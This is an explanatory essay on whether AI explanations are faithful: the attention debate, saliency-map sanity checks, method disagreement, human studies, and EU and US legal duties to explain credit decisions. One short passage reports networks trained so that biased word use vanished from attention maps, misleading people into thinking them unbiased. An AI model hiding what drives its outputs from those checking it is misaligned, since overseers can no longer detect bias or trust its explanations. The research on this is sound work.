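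Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. For a review that called a film a waste of time, the network gave "waste" a high weight and produced a rating of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). When they used weights that emphasised "was" instead, the rating was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by 0.006. For many other texts, they found very different weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They concluded that a map of the weights can't show which words were responsible, since "waste" and "was" can't both have been the main reason.

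Very different weights can give the same average. Suppose the network has computed −4 for "waste", −4 for "was" and 0 for "movie", and negative numbers count towards a bad rating. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an average of −3.8, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The number for "was" is negative only because the network has already mixed in information from the words around it. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes the problem. They found an exception in hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are nearly enough to make the diagnosis and changing the weights did change the prediction.

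Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text and no trained network had produced them. The network reduces each film review, which averages 179 words, to a single number, so it is not surprising that other weights can give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the idea that there can be only one explanation, and wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

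They replaced the test with four of their own. In the simplest, they trained networks that had to give every word the same weight. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts, so they excluded those texts, arguing that attention can't explain much if the network doesn't need it. They also trained the original network eight times from different random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace had found for these patients were less remarkable than they seemed. But that variation is also a reason to be cautious about using the weights as an explanation.

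Next, they trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. The weights could differ a fair amount with little change in the predictions, but not as much as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. Finally, they used the weights in a simpler model that processes each word separately, and measured how well it did. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

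| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film comments | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model more than any others, except on anaemia, where the alternative weights did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention learns something meaningful about the words. But the test shows only that the weights are informative about the task, not that they are faithful to the network, because a word can be a useful clue that a review is negative even if this network didn't rely on it.

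The two sets of experiments are compatible. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different attention weights can give the same predictions, and they agree that this is a reason for caution if you want the one true account of what a network did. They disagree with Jain and Wallace about whether an explanation has to be that account. If it only has to be plausible, a second plausible explanation doesn't count against it. Even on the stricter standard, a network trained to use different weights may work differently, in which case each set of weights could be faithful to its own network.

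### Attention in newer work

In *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the debate three years later and found that the answer depends on the task. According to one study they describe, changing the attention weights has little effect when the network reads a single text, as in judging a review, but makes the results much worse when it has to relate two texts, as in translation.

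Part of the original case against attention has also weakened. Researchers had judged attention by how well it correlated with other attribution methods, as Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. In an earlier comparison that Bibal and colleagues describe, Neely's team found that those other methods also agreed only slightly with one another, and concluded that agreement shouldn't be a criterion. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose.

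Language models today have many sets of attention weights, called heads, in every layer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites early studies in which the heads with the highest weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore tried to learn which heads to trust. They define influence exactly: a part of the text influences an answer if removing it makes the model less likely to write that answer. To score a method, they remove the k parts that it ranks highest and calculate

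drop = log p(answer | whole text) − log p(answer | text without those parts)

If the probability of the answer falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, its logarithm drops by log 4, or about 1.4. A larger drop means the method found parts that mattered more.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each one 32 times, and gave each attention head a coefficient so that the weighted attention predicted the effects of the removals. The method needs no removals for new texts, yet it did about as well as methods that make dozens for each text. In one example, a model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. Their method highlighted the relevant distances, while a plain average over all heads gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary word.

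Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained the method to predict the effects of removing passages and then tested it on the same task, so the result shows only that the method can predict those effects. It did so even for texts that were not in its training data. When they deleted the passages with low scores and asked the model again, its answers improved, so the scores were also useful in practice. Raw attention weights are therefore unreliable as explanations, but researchers can use the information in them to build a better one. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), whether attention itself shows how a model works is still contested.

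### Scrambling the network

For image models, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the pixels by importance. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and drew a new map after each layer.

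Maps based on the plain gradient changed when the network's weights were randomized, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produces cleaner maps, but these hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A map that would look the same without the training can't help someone find a fault in the network.

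In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network could classify it. They compare the shuffling to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stays the same after the diagnoses are randomised can't have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

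Some methods do well or badly depending on how researchers compare the maps. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after researchers had scrambled several of the model's layers, but the signs of the pixels' scores were no longer related to the original ones. The method therefore does well only if the comparison includes the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to the scrambling.

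Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and a map for an untrained network might too. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed here. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld worried that the test may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

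Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless method can get an excellent score. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB measures how far the maps vary together, σ_A² and σ_B² how much each varies on its own, and C is a constant. If a method colours pixels at random, its maps before and after scrambling are unrelated, so σ_AB is about zero and the measured similarity is very low. The test then counts the method as highly sensitive to the network, although it never looked at the network.

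Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers of a network don't respond to the lake behind a fish, the later layers can't either, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank in both cases. This argument applies only while some trained layers remain, and Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled entire networks. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked as important and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, reversing their order in the randomization test.

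A saliency map may change only because it is noisy, so a change doesn't show that the method is right. But if the map stays the same in a task where it should change, that is still good evidence against the method.

### When methods disagree

People who use these methods at work usually don't run such tests. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

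For most of them, a disagreement meant that two methods listed different top features, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, because different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is

number of features in both top-k lists / k

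Compared with the average applicant, the loan applicant lost the most points for her income, but compared with her sister, she lost points only for her missed payment. If we compare only the top feature in each explanation (k = 1), the feature agreement is 0, although both explanations are true. If we compare the top three (k = 3), it is always 1, because the model has only three features. Agreement may therefore be low because two methods were used to answer different questions, or high only because k was large.

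Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The samples were small, and people in other industries may behave differently, but the participants had more experience with such tools than most people who receive explanations.

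One interviewee had seen two explanations of a refused loan. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the second, it counted against refusal. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This judges the explanations by their plausibility, as most people probably would. If the model had learned something absurd about bankruptcies, the second explanation could be the faithful one.

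*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. Users would then not have to choose between methods, and the models might be simpler. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so their explanations would still need to be tested separately.

### What people do with explanations

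Experiments with people can show whether an explanation is plausible or useful, but the results are easy to misread. In one study that Bibal and colleagues describe, judges looked at the three words with the highest attention weights in each of 200 texts and decided whether those words were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely, which shows that people share an idea of what a sensible explanation looks like, but they could not know what the network had used.

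Danish Pruthi and others showed that an explanation can convince people and still be wrong. According to Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi's team trained networks on gender-biased data, so that the predictions depended heavily on words such as pronouns, and penalised the networks for giving those words high attention weights. The networks went on using the words, but the words disappeared from the attention maps, and people who looked at the maps wrongly believed that the networks were unbiased.

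Technical training doesn't seem to be enough to keep people from misjudging explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, which found that data scientists did not understand common interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the same study as evidence that even experts trust explanations too much.

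Trust is therefore a poor measure of an explanation's success. When a model is bad, a useful explanation may lower people's trust in it, and one that raises their trust is harmful. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention correlates well with other measures of importance, and concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation even in those tasks. It would be more informative to measure whether people rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

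Even a faithful explanation may not help people catch a model's mistakes. A model that people can read needs no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it. Yet Krishna and colleagues cite a finding by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. This is a problem for the view that readable models are enough, since catching mistakes is one of the main reasons for wanting them.

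An unfaithful explanation can also help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon prefer the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Their example is extreme, but the same effect occurs to some degree whenever explanations look better for correct answers than for wrong ones.

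### What each test can refute

Since none of these tests provides a general answer key, it helps to ask what claim each could prove wrong.

| Test | Claim it can refute | Why passing is not proof |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the features ranked highest | The output depends on these features | The altered input may be so unusual that the output changes for that reason |
| Scramble the weights | The map reflects what the network learned | Random noise passes |
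| Plant a known answer | The method finds what this model must be using | It may fail on models and data without a planted answer |
| Predict the model's output on new inputs | The explanation shows how the model will behave | Predictions can be right for the wrong reason |
| Give people a task | The explanation helps these people with this task | An unfaithful explanation can help too |

Removal can also make a correct explanation look wrong. In the earlier "(a and b) or c" example, c alone guarantees the result, but setting c to false doesn't change the output, because a and b are still true. A researcher who removed only c would wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant.

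One test of an explanation is whether it predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. This doesn't require already knowing the right explanation, because anyone can run the model and check the predictions. But the test can't show how the model works, since Rudin's copy that used race would pass it almost perfectly. In the hint experiments on chains of thought, researchers instead add a hint to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it.

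Planting a feature that determines the label comes closest to providing an answer key for explanations, but only if the model can't succeed without using that feature. In Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs, only the espresso could reveal the label, because the baboon carried no information about it. But the network was right only about 77% of the time, and when it was wrong, it may not have been using the espresso.

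Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, made artificial images of shapes in which they knew which shapes an explanation should pick out. They tested networks of their own design, which calculate a coefficient for every pixel, multiply it by the pixel's value and add up the results to get the prediction. The coefficients are part of the calculation, not an account of it produced afterwards. One version classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the right shapes little better than chance. This shows that an explanation can add up exactly to the prediction without helping a person identify the right shapes.

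At first, most of the other versions found the shapes better than Grad-CAM did. But after Lobet and Chiaromonte tuned the cutoff for which pixels to count, their networks needed extra training techniques to match Grad-CAM. They designed both the networks and the images, so others would need to repeat the comparison. One of their criteria for faithfulness is that the map matches the relevant object. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, that is a mistake whenever the model can succeed without relying on that object. If a network recognises cats by the litter box next to them, a faithful map should highlight the litter box.

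The tests of an explanation need testing too. Oikarinen and colleagues checked the tests used for descriptions of neurons, using two checks based on those by Adebayo and colleagues.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, for much the same reason as Rudin. They think researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input instead of collecting counterexamples. For example, a lender with a neural network could take 1,000 refused applications, set the feature that the explanation ranks first to its average value, and run the network again. If 850 of the refusals turn into approvals, the lender has a figure that applicants can understand and that it can test on the next 1,000 refusals.

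## What must an explanation contain when the law requires one?

Unlike researchers, a court must decide what counts as an explanation when a company and a customer disagree about whether the company has given one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) had to do this in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had turned down a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

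### The dispute over CK's score

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic behind the decision. The company challenged the order in a federal court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 the court found that she couldn't understand from this how her score had come about. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce it, so CK took the city to court.

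There were also signs that the information was false. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the operator had concluded from the actual assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the company should disclose at least the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court thought only this much disclosure would make the information verifiable, and it asked the Court of Justice what EU law requires.

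### Why a formula is not enough

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court began by comparing translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words are closer to "useful", the Romanian one to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones to "significant", while the English and German words can also mean "easy to understand". The Court decided that these meanings complement each other.

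The court held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must explain its method even if the method is complicated.

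The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own view of it, and the Court reasoned that they can't do either properly if they don't understand why the decision went against them. For a credit score, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the Court left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough.

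The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it reported to CK, the company has to explain how it arrived at the real one. The explanation about equal weighting was easy enough to understand, but that wouldn't help the company if it had used some other method.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer can see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at risk, and the Court of Justice found it incompatible with the GDPR. So the formula and the other customers' scores could help an official check an explanation, even though they would be a poor explanation to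 give CK.

### Who can ask, and about which decisions?

Before this ruling, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the regulation mentions one explicitly only in recital 71, part of its introduction, and that some scholars thought people had only a limited right to be informed. The Court relied on that recital to conclude that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The paper adds that the EU's consumer credit directive uses similar language, so the GDPR is an important guide to what lenders must explain under that directive.

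The EU's AI Act has a separate right, in Article 86. The main provisions are:

| Provision | Decisions it covers | What people can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Information about the logic, without having to ask |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same | An explanation on request |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same | Protection from such decisions, unless a contract, a law or their consent allows them |
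| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with similar effects | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

When a contract or consent allows an automated decision, Article 22 also lets people ask for human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the result.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company's choice depends heavily on the score. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, describes the ruling. Before it, the condition that a decision be fully automated seemed to exempt credit agencies, because other companies acted on their scores. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, only calculated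 a score, and the phone operator refused the contract.

Wendehorst and Dorffner think that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for Article 86, but that the article still covers somewhat more than the ruling does. They read it as covering any use of a high-risk system that could by its nature substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those for credit scoring, hiring, school admissions, public benefits, and life and health insurance, but not those for detecting financial fraud. They also argue that a company can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming that the system played only a minor role.

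Someone who invokes Article 86 must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by a fully automated system would probably still rely on the GDPR.

### Have the dates changed?

The GDPR's rules have applied since May 2018. Article 86 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the requirements for high-risk systems of the kind covered by Article 86 to 2 December 2027.

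The amending regulation, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), doesn't change Article 86 itself, so the right has formally existed since August. But the regulation postpones until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It seems to follow that someone refused a loan in December 2026 can't yet use Article 86 effectively, and that many older systems will stay exempt after 2027. This is an inference from the text, and a court could read it differently.

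The GDPR may change too. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected to the European Commission's proposal that Article 22 should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then reported that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop this change. The security company usd writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that agreement on the parts of the package outside the AI Act is expected in the first half of 2027.

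### What American lenders must say

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, whether a person or a program made the decision. A lender can't simply write that the applicant's score was too low or that she didn't meet its internal standards.

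The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly.

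For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Both are feature attributions, but they use different baselines, so they can produce different notices. Compared with the average applicant, the loan applicant in the earlier example lost 4 points for her income and 3 for her missed payment. Suppose that applicants who only just pass have, on average, an income of 3, half a missed payment and a year and a half as a customer, for a score of 10.5. Compared with them, she lost 3 points for her missed payment and none for her income. The first notice would list both reasons, and the second would list only the missed payment.

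An American notice can therefore be accurate and easy to read without telling the applicant what would have changed the result. A single counterfactual does tell her that, but it can omit a principal reason for the refusal. If the lender told her only that an income of $35,000 would have been enough, it would leave out her missed payment, which is a principal reason under either method.

### Which explanations would the European ruling accept?

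The Court didn't discuss the methods that machine-learning researchers use, so these judgments are inferences from its wording:

| Explanation | Would it be enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's short formula with the applicant's figures | Probably, with a sentence on what it means | She can follow the calculation |
| All the weights of a neural network | No | This is a complex formula and nothing more |
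| A full account of a network's mechanism | Probably not | It would describe every step |
| Several counterfactuals and a list of the data used | Probably | The Court itself suggested something similar |
| Shapley values | Perhaps | They depend on a comparison that the lender would have to explain |
| An abductive explanation | Probably not alone | It omits data that the model used |
| A simpler copy of the model | Only if it works in the same way | The Court asked for the principles "actually applied" |
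| A chain of thought | Only with evidence that the model relied on it | The same |

For the loan applicant, the lender could write:

> We used your income, your missed payments and your years as a customer. You scored 8 points and needed 10. With no missed payments, you would have scored 14. With an income of $35,000, you would have scored 10.

The first sentence is there because a counterfactual includes only the data it changes, and the Court wants people to know which of their data a company used. An abductive explanation would also be incomplete. It would list her income and missed payment, which guarantee the refusal, but omit her years as a customer, which the lender also used.

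Whether an explanation based on Shapley values is lawful could depend on the choice of value function. Conditioning can assign nonzero values to features the model doesn't use, so a lender that used it might tell an applicant that her address had counted against her when the model didn't use her address at all. Independent replacement avoids that mistake, but the values alone still wouldn't tell the applicant how different data would have changed the result.

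The Court's hypothetical concerns changes to the data in the applicant's file. The letter correctly describes how the lender treated her data, but it isn't a reliable forecast of what would happen if her circumstances changed, because one change, such as working more hours, could affect several figures at once.

### Can an explanation be both intelligible and faithful?

The Court requires a concise explanation that describes what the company actually did, and doesn't accept complexity as an excuse. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong challenges this ruling, because it implies that a lender that uses a large neural network can't give an account of the whole model that is both concise and faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg have similar doubts.

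One way to comply is to follow Rudin's advice and use a model that people can read. Another is to make a few true statements about a complicated model, as the lender's letter does about a simple one. A lender can rerun a neural network with a different income without understanding the network, and an official could check the result the same way. Rudin's argument doesn't rule this out, since such statements aren't meant to replace the model. But it is unclear whether they would always count as explaining the "procedure and principles". A lender that used 300 pieces of data would have to choose a few changes to report, and the Court gave no rule for choosing them.

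That choice affects whether the applicant can contest the refusal. Suppose the missed payment on her file is her bank's mistake. If the lender mentions only the higher income, its statement is true and easy to understand, but she has no reason to suspect the error that led to the refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2017 argument by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that even an accurate attribution isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. The GDPR also lets her request her data, which could reveal the mistake, but she would have to know that it was worth asking.
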